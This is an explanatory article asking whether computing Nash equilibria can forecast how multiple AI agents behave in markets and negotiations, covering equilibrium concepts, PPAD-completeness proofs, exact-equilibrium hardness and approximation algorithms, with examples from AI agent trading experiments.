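# Can Nash equilibrium computation predict how several AI agents will behave?

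## What would it mean to predict AI agents with a Nash equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing only its own. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and game theorists now use it so routinely that Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues call it the field's "default solution concept" in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023).

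An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf. If several agents are going to meet in a market or a negotiation, an analyst could list each agent's options and aims, compute a Nash equilibrium and treat it as a forecast. This approach is attractive because it needs no record of how the agents have behaved before.

Meetings of this kind already happen. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was launching a marketplace where agents hire one another and settle payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a large economy of such agents to emerge unplanned and to run too fast for direct human oversight.

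For a week in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became that agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting their owners. In the market that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Each agent had its own owner's prices and wishes in its instructions but had to guess everyone else's. Such private information is typical of agents that trade or negotiate.

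### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game in the technical sense has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, gives the standard formal definition of a game as a finite set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a payoff to every combination of strategies. This description, written out as a table, is the game's normal form.

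A player can choose among strategies at random, using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's strategies. An example is playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of the individual probabilities. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all combinations, weighted by these probabilities.

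A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against fixed strategies of the others. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, write σᵢ for player i's mixed strategy, σ₋ᵢ for everybody else's, and Uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative σᵢ′,

Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

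An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes this a little. It is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own, so one subtracts ε from the right-hand side. The size of ε means nothing without a scale for the payoffs, and the usual convention is to make them run from 0 to 1. (Some authors prefer −1 to 1. A given ε on that scale is only half as large on the other.)

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may use mixed strategies. Rock-paper-scissors shows why mixed strategies are needed. If both players make definite choices, one of them can always do better by switching, but each playing every move a third of the time at random is an equilibrium. Nash's proof doesn't give a practical way to find an equilibrium, and finding one belongs to a class of problems, PPAD, that computer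 scientists believe to be hard in general.

To see what an equilibrium forecast looks like, suppose three AI agents decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has only enough business for one. An agent that stays out gets 0, an agent that enters alone gets 1, and if more than one enters, each entrant gets −1.

Suppose all three enter with the same probability p. From the point of view of any one agent, the other two both stay out with probability (1−p)², and then entering pays 1. Otherwise it pays −1. The expected payoff from entering is therefore

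(1−p)² − [1 − (1−p)²] = 2(1−p)² − 1.

If this were above 0, every agent would prefer to enter for certain, but then p would be 1 and the payoff from entering would be −1. If it were below 0, every agent would stay out, but then a lone entrant would get 1. Neither case is stable, so entering and staying out must be worth the same in equilibrium. This means 2(1−p)² = 1, which gives p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

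The resulting forecast is that nobody enters about 35% of the time, exactly one agent enters about 44% of the time, and two or three enter the remaining 21% of the time. An analyst would learn almost nothing from a single round about whether the forecast was right. The game also has asymmetric equilibria, such as one agent entering and two staying out.

The same example illustrates ε. If each agent enters with probability 0.3 instead of 0.293, entering is worth −0.02, and an agent that switches to staying out gains 0.006, which few people would care about. When payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gain is 0.003, so this is a 0.003-Nash equilibrium.

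### Private information

Real agents seldom know each other's circumstances as well as these three do. Suppose entering also has a cost. Each agent's cost is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each agent learns only its own. This is a game of imperfect information, in which a player must act without knowing everything that has happened.

A strategy is now a rule that turns a cost into a decision. The natural rule is to enter when the cost is below some threshold t. Because all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each of the other agents enters with probability t as well, and an agent whose cost is exactly t should find the two options equally good:

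2(1−t)² − 1 = t.

The solution is t = (5 − √17)/4, about 0.219. No agent randomises any longer, but an outsider who cannot see the costs would see each agent enter about 22% of the time, apparently at random.

To get this answer, the analyst had to know how the costs were distributed and assume that the agents knew it too. These assumptions are harmless in a toy example with three agents. In a market like Anthropic's, the equivalent would be a probability distribution over what each of 69 people might accept for each of their possessions.

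The extensive form shows who learned what and when, which a normal-form table does not. It lays the game out as a tree of moves, chance events and observations. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Suppose each of three agents can have either a low or a high cost, so that chance can deal the costs in eight ways. An agent that draws a low cost cannot tell which of four deals has occurred. Those four points form one information set, so the agent must act the same way, or with the same probabilities, at all of them. The agent has a second information set for a high cost, and with two actions available at each set, it has four complete plans. Listing every agent's plans in a table turns the tree back into a normal form.

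Much of the theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets what it has observed or done. A negotiating program that discards the beginning of a long conversation to save memory violates this assumption.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

Most of the good news about equilibria comes from a narrow class of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The minimax theorem, first proved by John von Neumann, says that in such a game it does not matter who has to commit first. If A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, then

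maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy.

On the left side of the equation, the first player announces a mixed strategy and the opponent chooses the most damaging reply. On the right side, the opponent announces first. Both sides equal the same number, which is called the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each option a third of the time.

In the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2018) shows that the Nash equilibria of these games are exactly the pairs of strategies that secure the value. If both players secure the value, neither can do better by changing strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, if one player's strategy doesn't secure the value, either that player could do better by switching to one that does, or the opponent has a profitable reply, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

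It follows that every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. Equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that if the first player takes its strategy from one equilibrium and the second takes its strategy from another, the result is still an equilibrium, so the players don't need to coordinate. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least the value of the game in expectation, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is far more useful than a forecast to someone deploying an agent against strangers, because they don't need to predict how those opponents will behave.

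All of this can fail when two players' interests are not strictly opposed. In an example Roughgarden uses, Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than alone. Eating together is worth 2 to the one who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. Both going to the Italian restaurant is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the Thai one. If Alice follows the first equilibrium and Bob follows the second, she goes to the Italian restaurant, he goes to the Thai one, and they eat alone. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, and they eat apart five times out of nine.

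In the market-entry game, too, the equilibrium strategy protects an agent only if the others also play it. An agent that enters with the equilibrium probability of 0.293 has an expected payoff of 0 if the others do the same, but it loses an average of 0.293 per round if the two others always enter.

The restriction to two players matters as much as the restriction to zero-sum payoffs. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The new game has all the difficulties of the original.

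### Learning, and play that is not independent

Agents may learn their strategies through practice. In self-play, copies or versions of a learning program play one another and update from the results. Researchers have used self-play in games for some time, and Hao and colleagues describe recent systems that train language models with it on multi-turn text games.

Such learning is commonly measured by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing paper would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, so a player who broke even over those 100 rounds has a regret of 0.3 per round.

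Play does not always reach a Nash equilibrium when every player has low regret, and two looser concepts cover more of the possible outcomes. One is the correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over the players' actions in which no player gains by departing from the action recommended to it. A traffic light is a familiar example, since a driver who sees green does best to go when the other driver sees red. In the market-entry game, a broker could pick one of the three agents at random, tell it to enter and tell the other two to stay out. No agent would gain by disobeying, and each would earn 1/3 on average, compared with 0 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

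In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by ignoring recommendations and committing in advance to one fixed strategy. This condition is easier to meet than the one for a correlated equilibrium, because a player who must decide before hearing its recommendation has less information. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one, so moving from each concept to the next allows more possible outcomes and makes the prediction vaguer.

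### What an equilibrium prediction claims

Anyone who predicts that a group of agents will play a particular Nash equilibrium is claiming that an analyst can compute it, that the agents will reach an equilibrium, and that the computed equilibrium describes what they do. People often fail to separate these three claims, and evidence for one supports the others less than it seems to.

Roughgarden warns against assuming that players can reach an equilibrium quickly because a fast algorithm can compute it, or that they will not reach one because computing it is provably hard. The fast method for two-player zero-sum games is linear programming, a general optimisation technique that looks nothing like how players make decisions, so its existence is little evidence that independent players would reach the same result. Predicting whether they would requires a plausible account of how they adjust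 their play over time. Milionis and colleagues show that no rule of adjustment meeting a few basic conditions converges to Nash equilibria in every game, and they conclude that the concept is an incomplete description of how agents may behave in the long run.

Even if agents reach an equilibrium, it may not be the one the analyst computed. For example, if two people want to meet somewhere in Manhattan but have not agreed on a place, both going to the same street corner is an equilibrium, whichever corner it is. An analyst can easily compute one of these equilibria, but that doesn't help predict where either person will go.

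We have to observe behaviour to know whether an equilibrium describes it. Some of the evidence comes from people. *Competing for congestible goods* reports an experiment in which participants chose between a cheap car park with few spaces and a more expensive one with unlimited room, a decision much like whether to enter a crowded market. With one cheap space for every four drivers, the group as a whole mostly behaved as the Nash equilibrium predicted. With up to one space for every two drivers, far fewer people tried the cheap car park than predicted, sometimes little more than half the number. The researchers could compute the equilibrium in both conditions, so the prediction did not fail because the equilibrium was too hard to compute.

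There is less evidence for AI agents, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that very little is known about how they behave in complex real-world settings with many agents. The trading experiment suggests one thing a calculation might miss. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same owners and instructions, but gave some participants a weaker model in two of the runs. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Across items that sold more than once, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A game based on the owners' prices and wishes would have the same equilibria in all four runs. To capture the difference, the analyst would also have to include each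 model's abilities in the game.

An equilibrium prediction can also fail because the analyst has the wrong payoffs. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a chat of about five minutes. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its employee's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. An analyst who computed an equilibrium from the employees' true preferences would have used different payoffs from those the agents acted on.

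## How hard is it to compute an exact Nash equilibrium?

Forecasting with Nash equilibrium requires an algorithm that computes an equilibrium from a payoff table. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for games in general, despite half a century of attempts, and gives strong evidence that none exists.

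The hard part of computing an exact Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is working out which strategies each player uses with positive probability. Once those are known, as Goldberg (2011) points out in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, linear programming easily finds the probabilities. If each player has 10 strategies, there are about a million combinations, which a computer can easily try, but with 50 strategies each there are about 10³⁰, which is too many.

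### Why NP-hardness is the wrong test

The usual evidence that a problem has no efficient algorithm is a proof that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. A standard example is satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, or report that there are none. A problem is NP-hard if one can efficiently translate every problem in NP into it, so an efficient algorithm for it would solve them all efficiently. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is called NP-complete.

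In a two-player game, it is easy to check whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium by computing whether either player could earn more by switching strategies while the opponent's stays fixed. But finding an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-complete. The mathematician Nimrod Megiddo showed that this is because every game has an equilibrium, whereas a logical formula may have no solution.

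Proving that a formula has no solution is ordinarily hard, because the only sure way may be to try every combination of values. Suppose, though, that someone could translate any formula into a game, so that every equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula had a solution. If a formula had none, you could prove it by presenting an equilibrium of its game for others to check. Every formula without a solution would then have a short proof of that fact. According to Goldberg, complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as an efficient algorithm for SAT.

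### The End-of-the-Line problem

In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou proposed sorting such problems by the reason a solution must exist. Goldberg illustrates the idea with a maze that has a single entrance. Even without a map, we know that an explorer who walks in must eventually reach a dead end or a fork, because a corridor without forks has to end somewhere.

The class PPAD is based on a similar argument about directed graphs, which are points, called vertices, joined by arrows. In the End-of-the-Line problem, every vertex has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. We are given one vertex with an arrow going out and none coming in. The task is to find any other vertex with exactly one arrow, which is either the end of a path or the start of another path.

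Here is a small example with eight vertices, labelled by three binary digits:

000 → 101 → 011 → 110

001 → 100

010 → 111 → 010

The path from the known starting point, 000, ends at 110, which is a solution. The vertices 001 and 100 are also solutions because they are the two ends of a separate path. The last two vertices form a loop and are not solutions.

The path from 000 has to end because it never visits the same vertex twice and there are only finitely many vertices. It cannot return to 000, which has no incoming arrow. Every other vertex on the path has only one incoming arrow, which is the one we followed to first reach it, so we cannot arrive there from anywhere else.

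With eight vertices this is trivial. The problem becomes hard when the graph is too large to write out. If the labels have n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ vertices, and the input describes the arrows between them with two small circuits. Given a label, one circuit computes a possible successor and the other a possible predecessor. There is an arrow from v to w if the first circuit turns v into w and the second turns w back into v. This makes it easy to find any vertex's neighbours and to check a proposed solution. But with labels of 100 digits, the path may have up to 2¹⁰⁰ vertices, and a computer following it at a billion steps a second could need 40 trillion years. A faster method would have to jump ahead along a path that arbitrary circuits define.

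PPAD consists of the problems that one can efficiently translate into End-of-the-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if one can also efficiently translate End-of-the-Line into it. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore let one solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

### From a game to a path

To show that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, Daskalakis and colleagues had to translate between games and paths in both directions. Turning a game into a path is the easier direction, and Nash's existence proof already contained most of it.

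Nash defined a function that takes everybody's mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would earn that player more. If nobody can gain by changing, the function leaves the strategies as they are. An equilibrium is therefore a point that the function does not move, called a fixed point. The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a solid shape such as a disc or a cube into itself has a fixed point.

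One can find an approximate fixed point by following a path. In two dimensions, the method divides the shape into many small triangles and colours each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a triangle has corners of all three colours, the function moves them in three conflicting directions. A continuous function moves nearby points in almost the same way, so this can happen only where it hardly moves them at all.

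We can find a three-coloured triangle by treating every edge between a red and a yellow corner as a door. We can arrange the colours on the outer boundary so that it has exactly one door, and we enter there. If the third corner of the triangle we enter is red or yellow, the triangle has exactly one other door, and we go through it. If the third corner is blue, the triangle has all three colours and we stop. The walk cannot branch, revisit a triangle or leave the shape, so it must end at a three-coloured triangle. This is the End-of-the-Line problem, with triangles as vertices and doors as arrows. The number of triangles can be exponentially large, because the grid must be fine and a game with many strategies has many dimensions.

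### From a path to a game

The opposite translation was the new part of the proof. It turns any End-of-the-Line graph into a game, and any equilibrium of that game gives a solution to the End-of-the-Line problem.

Daskalakis and colleagues first draw the graph inside a cube. They divide the cube into tiny cells and define a function that moves the centre of each cell a very short distance in one of four directions: along the first axis, along the second, along the third, or backwards along all three at once. These four movements add up to zero. The function has an approximate fixed point only where cells of all four kinds meet. Most cell centres move in the same direction, and the arrows of the graph become long, thin strands of cells whose centres move in the other three directions. They lay out the strands so that all four kinds of cell meet only at places that correspond to solutions of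 the original problem.

Next, they build a game that computes this function. Three players, each choosing 0 or 1, represent a point in the cube. Each player's probability of choosing 1 is one coordinate. Other players extract the binary digits of these coordinates, simulate the circuits that define the graph, and compute how far the function would move the point. A last group of players forces the three coordinates to equal their values after the move. This is possible only if the function leaves the point where it is, so in any equilibrium of the game, the three players represent a fixed point.

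The players can do arithmetic because of the way their payoffs depend on one another. *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (Chen and Deng, 2005) describes an addition gate. A slightly simplified version has two input players x and y, an output player z, and a go-between w. X, Y and Z are the probabilities that x, y and z choose 1. The payoffs are as follows.

- If w chooses 1, it earns a point if x chooses 1 and another point if y chooses 1, for an expected payoff of X + Y.
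- If w chooses 0, it earns a point if z chooses 1, for an expected payoff of Z.
- Player z earns a point if its action matches w's.

Suppose X is 0.3 and Y is 0.4. If Z were 0.8, w would prefer 0, since 0.8 is more than 0.7. But then z would do best by always choosing 0 to match w, which would make Z 0 instead of 0.8. If Z were 0.6, w would prefer 1, z would always choose 1 as well, and Z would be 1 instead of 0.6. If Z is exactly 0.7, w is indifferent and can choose each action half the time, which makes z indifferent too. So Z must equal X + Y in equilibrium, even though no player is trying to add. (If the sum is more than 1, the same reasoning gives Z = 1.)

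Comparing two numbers is harder, because no gate can do it perfectly. A perfect comparison gate would output 1 if its input was above ½ and 0 otherwise. Suppose another gate set that input to 1 minus the output. An input above ½ would produce an output of 1, which would make the input 0. An input of ½ or less would produce an output of 0, which would make the input 1. The game would then have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. Actual comparison gates can output anything when the two numbers are equal. Daskalakis and colleagues get around this by computing the function at many nearby points and averaging the results, so an occasional faulty comparison has little effect.

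The resulting game has so many players that its payoff table would be too large to write down. With 300 players and two actions each, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore sort the players into three groups, so that no two players in a group affect each other or the same third player. They then replace each group with a single representative, who chooses both a member of the group and an action for that member. A representative might choose only the members with the best payoffs. To prevent this, the three representatives also play a high-stakes game resembling rock-paper-scissors, which they can play well only by choosing every member with about the same probability.

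This leaves a three-player game with a table of manageable size. An efficient algorithm for three-player games would thus solve End-of-the-Line and everything else in PPAD. The construction tolerates small errors, so it is enough for the algorithm to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, as long as ε is exponentially small. (The proof uses a stricter kind of ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player ever uses a strategy that is more than ε worse than the best one, but one can efficiently convert between the two.)

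### Two players are enough

Daskalakis and colleagues first announced the result in 2005 for games with four or more players. Chen and Deng extended it to three players, as did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou independently. Chen and Deng then proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too. Many people had expected two-player games to be easier, because if the payoffs are fractions, there is always an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions, and methods related to linear programming apply. Daskalakis and colleagues had conjectured in earlier versions of their work that an efficient algorithm existed for two-player games.

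The addition gate shows how this is possible. The payoff of w depends only on x, y and z, and the payoff of z depends only on w, so one representative can act for all the players that carry numbers and another for all the go-betweens. A gate that multiplied X by Y would not fit, because w would need a payoff that depended on x and y both choosing 1. A single opponent representing both x and y plays for only one of them at a time, so w's expected payoff can only be a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities. Chen and Deng's construction avoids this problem because it uses only addition, subtraction, comparison, logical operations and multiplication by constants.

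Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players if the game is general-sum, meaning that the payoffs need not add up to a constant. The two-player problem is easy only if the players' interests are strictly opposed, although it is often mistakenly thought to be easy for all two-player games and to become hard with three players.

Zero-sum payoffs do not make equilibria easier to compute in general when there are three players. Adding a dummy player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game without changing the original players' equilibria, so an efficient algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would also solve all two-player general-sum games. The same difficulty applies if three or more AI agents trade in a market where one agent's profit is always a loss for the others.

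### What a third player adds

With three or more players, it may be impossible even to write an exact equilibrium as a list of fractions. In the symmetric equilibrium of the three-agent market-entry game, each agent enters with probability 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational. That game also has equilibria in which every agent makes a definite choice, but some three-player games, including one in Nash's original paper, have only irrational equilibria.

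The reason is that expected payoffs now involve products of probabilities. In a two-player game, the probabilities that make a player indifferent solve linear equations, which have fractional solutions when their coefficients are fractions. With three players, the chance that both of an agent's rivals stay out is (1−p)², so the equation contains a square.

With more players, an exact equilibrium can be harder even to write down. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (2025) describes games for every number of players from four up in which each player has two actions, all payoffs are 0, 1 or 2, and the only equilibrium has probabilities that no formula with square roots, cube roots or higher roots can express. One can instead specify such a probability as a solution of a polynomial equation, but the polynomial can be very long. In *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*,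 Orzech and Rinard (2026) prove that there is a game with ten players, two actions each and 10,240 entries in its payoff table whose equilibrium probabilities need a polynomial with 1,334,962 non-zero coefficients.

*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such examples that no finite algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium in general. This is true if the answer must be written with fractions or roots, but a program could still describe the numbers indirectly through polynomials like these.

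Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP in 2010 to classify the exact problem. It contains the problems solvable by finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum, minimum and fractional constants. Computing an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for this class. PPAD corresponds to the part of FIXP in which the function is piecewise linear, which excludes multiplying two variables, the same operation that two-player games cannot carry out.

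A forecaster would be satisfied with probabilities that are correct to two decimal places, but an ε-Nash equilibrium does not guarantee even that accuracy, because its probabilities can be far from those of any exact equilibrium. Suppose one strategy always earns an agent 0.5 and another always earns it 0.499. In an exact equilibrium the agent never uses the worse strategy, but in a 0.001-Nash equilibrium it may use only that one.

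Getting close to an exact equilibrium is a harder problem. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that, with three or more players, finding probabilities close to those of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, even if each probability can be off by as much as some fixed amount below ½. The square-root sum problem is to decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is larger than a given whole number. The two quantities may agree to a great many digits, and at the time nobody had a polynomial-time method for comparing them.

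### Questions that are NP-hard

So far the task has been to find any one equilibrium, but someone making a forecast usually wants to know more. A regulator worried about pricing agents might ask whether the sellers' total profit exceeds some amount in any equilibrium, or whether a particular agent sometimes charges the highest price in one. Since a game can have several equilibria, a careful analyst would also ask whether the one they have found is the only one.

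All of these questions are NP-hard, even for two players. Megiddo's argument does not apply to them because the answer can be no. Every game has an equilibrium, but it may not have a second one, or one whose payoffs add up to at least 100. Goldberg notes that finding an equilibrium that guarantees one or both players a given payoff is also NP-complete. For games with more players, Becker and colleagues report that many such questions are hard for a class called ∃ℝ. A typical problem in this class is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

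It can also be hard to determine which equilibrium a given procedure would select. Homotopy methods start with a game that is easy to solve and gradually change it into the game of interest, tracking the equilibrium as the game changes. Goldberg surveys proofs that computing the equilibrium such a method reaches can be PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time, and it contains all of NP. Finding the equilibrium that such a method selects may therefore be harder than finding an arbitrary one.

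### If a computer cannot find an equilibrium, can agents play it?

Daskalakis and colleagues think these results matter mainly for conceptual reasons. They doubt that groups of rational players are more powerful than computers, and they summarise the consequence for economics as "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." If they are right, the difficulty of computing equilibria is a reason to doubt that agents will play them.

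The argument assumes that no efficient algorithm for the problem exists, which nobody has proved. PPAD lies between P, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and NP. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, and this could be true even if P and NP differ. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Most researchers still expect PPAD-complete problems to be hard.

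The argument also assumes that a group of agents cannot do anything a computer cannot. This is true almost by definition for AI agents, though one could dispute it for human markets. Suppose a company built agents that, in any two-player game, always settled into an exact equilibrium after a reasonable amount of computation. Anyone could then solve a game by having two of these agents play it and recording the strategies they arrived at. The agents would be an efficient algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. If no such algorithm exists, such agents cannot exist either, however intelligent they are.

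However, this only rules out agents that reach an equilibrium quickly in every game. PPAD-completeness describes the worst case, so most games could still be easy to solve. The proof relies on unusual games whose payoffs encode a circuit and include side bets with exponentially large stakes. There is no particular reason to expect an ordinary market to resemble them. Daskalakis and colleagues say that the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds equilibria of two-player games by following a path, appears to be efficient in practice. Some families of games also have enough structure for an efficient algorithm. For example, Becker and colleagues give polynomial-time methods, for several kinds of preferences, for games in which each citizen divides a share of a public budget among projects.

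Worst-case results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, which may be irrelevant to any input that occurs in practice. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow every algorithm for satisfiability must be. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. An efficient algorithm for Nash equilibria could be just as useless in practice. Conversely, a proof that no efficient algorithm exists would not establish whether a market with 20 agents is already too large for an equilibrium to be computed.

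The laptop argument is more convincing when it concerns a particular game. If good solvers have failed on a detailed model of some market, it would be surprising if the agents in that market found an exact equilibrium by haggling. But they might not need to find one. Whoever designs a marketplace could start with an equilibrium, write the rules around it and tell every agent what to do, just as someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, although others may be unable to work them out. Each agent would only have to check that it could not gain by doing something else, which is usually much easier than finding the equilibrium.

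## Can a rough approximation be computed quickly?

An analyst who forecasts a market can usually tolerate some error. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and no agent can gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies, the agents may not notice or care. PPAD-completeness concerns exact equilibria and ε-Nash equilibria with very small ε, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for ε = 0.01, but nobody has found one that works for every game, even with only two players.

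### Sampling from an equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium simple enough to find by trial and error. Their argument relies on sampling, and as in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population.

Suppose two players each have N actions, and take any exact equilibrium. Draw k actions at random from the first player's equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats, and let that player choose among the k draws with equal probability. Do the same for the second player.

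Now compare what an action earns against the opponent's sample with what it earns against the opponent's full equilibrium strategy. The payoff against the sample is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the two payoffs differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The players have 2N actions between them, so the probability that any action is off by this much is at most

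4N · e^(−kε²/2).

This is below 1 once k exceeds 2 ln(4N)/ε², so at least one pair of samples must have no such errors.

That pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Every action in a player's sample was a best response in the original equilibrium, so its payoff is still at most ε/2 below the player's equilibrium payoff. No action exceeded that payoff in the original equilibrium, so none now exceeds it by more than ε/2. A player can therefore gain at most ε by switching actions.

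Nobody has to know the original equilibrium to use this result. A program can try every pair of samples of size k and check each one. As Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, puts it, the running time is

N^O((log N)/ε²),

where the O hides a constant factor. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial. The exponent is not fixed, as it would be for a polynomial, but for a given ε it grows only as fast as the logarithm of N.

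The method is too slow to use in practice. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of 1,659 actions, which is more than the player has. There are over 10⁷⁰⁰ such samples for each player. Finding an exact equilibrium by trying every set of actions a player might use is also slow, but it involves only about 10³⁰¹ sets per player. At ε = 0.5 the sample size falls to 67 actions, but there are still more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible samples.

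### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

Yet a much simpler method reaches ε = 0.5 almost instantly. Li and Li (2026) describe it in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* as a warm-up for their own algorithm. The method starts with any strategy for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The first player plays each of its two strategies with probability 1/2, and the second player always plays its response.

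The first player plays a best response half the time and can gain at most 1 from switching the other half, so it gains at most ½ on average. Half the time, the second player faces the strategy it was responding to and gains nothing from switching, so it also gains at most ½ on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If the first player starts with rock, the second responds with paper, and the first responds to that with scissors. The algorithm then has the first player mix rock and scissors equally while the second always plays paper. The first player could gain 0.5 by always playing scissors, and the second could gain 0.25 by always playing rock. These strategies are therefore a 0.5-Nash equilibrium, but they are a very poor forecast of how the players would behave.

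Better algorithms start from an idea of Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis. They measure a pair of strategies by the larger of the two players' possible gains, and use linear programming to adjust both strategies a little at a time so that this number falls. When no small adjustment helps, they mix in some best responses. This guarantees about 0.3393, a record that stood for fifteen years until other researchers improved the final step and reached ⅓. (These guarantees all allow an additional error, which one can make as small as one likes.)

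On some games, both algorithms do as badly as their guarantees allow, so getting below ⅓ required a new algorithm. Li and Li found one in October 2026 that guarantees about 0.3095. OpenAI's programming agent Codex proposed it and developed the proof, using ways of mixing strategies from Li and Li's earlier work. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) cites a later refinement by Davit Gondauri that lowers the guarantee to 0.3092.

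For three players the best guarantee is ½. For larger groups, the usual method adds players one at a time. If an algorithm guarantees α for the existing players, the method fixes any action for the newcomer, runs the algorithm for everybody else, and finds the newcomer's best response to the result. The newcomer plays the fixed action with probability θ = 1/(2−α) and the best response otherwise, so it can gain at most θ by switching strategies. The others can gain at most α when the newcomer plays the fixed action and at most 1 otherwise, so their average gain is at most θα + (1−θ), which also equals θ.

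Starting from ½ for three players, this gives a guarantee of 1 − 1/(m−1) for m players, which is 0.67 for four, 0.75 for five, 0.89 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. No player can ever gain more than 1, so with many players the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

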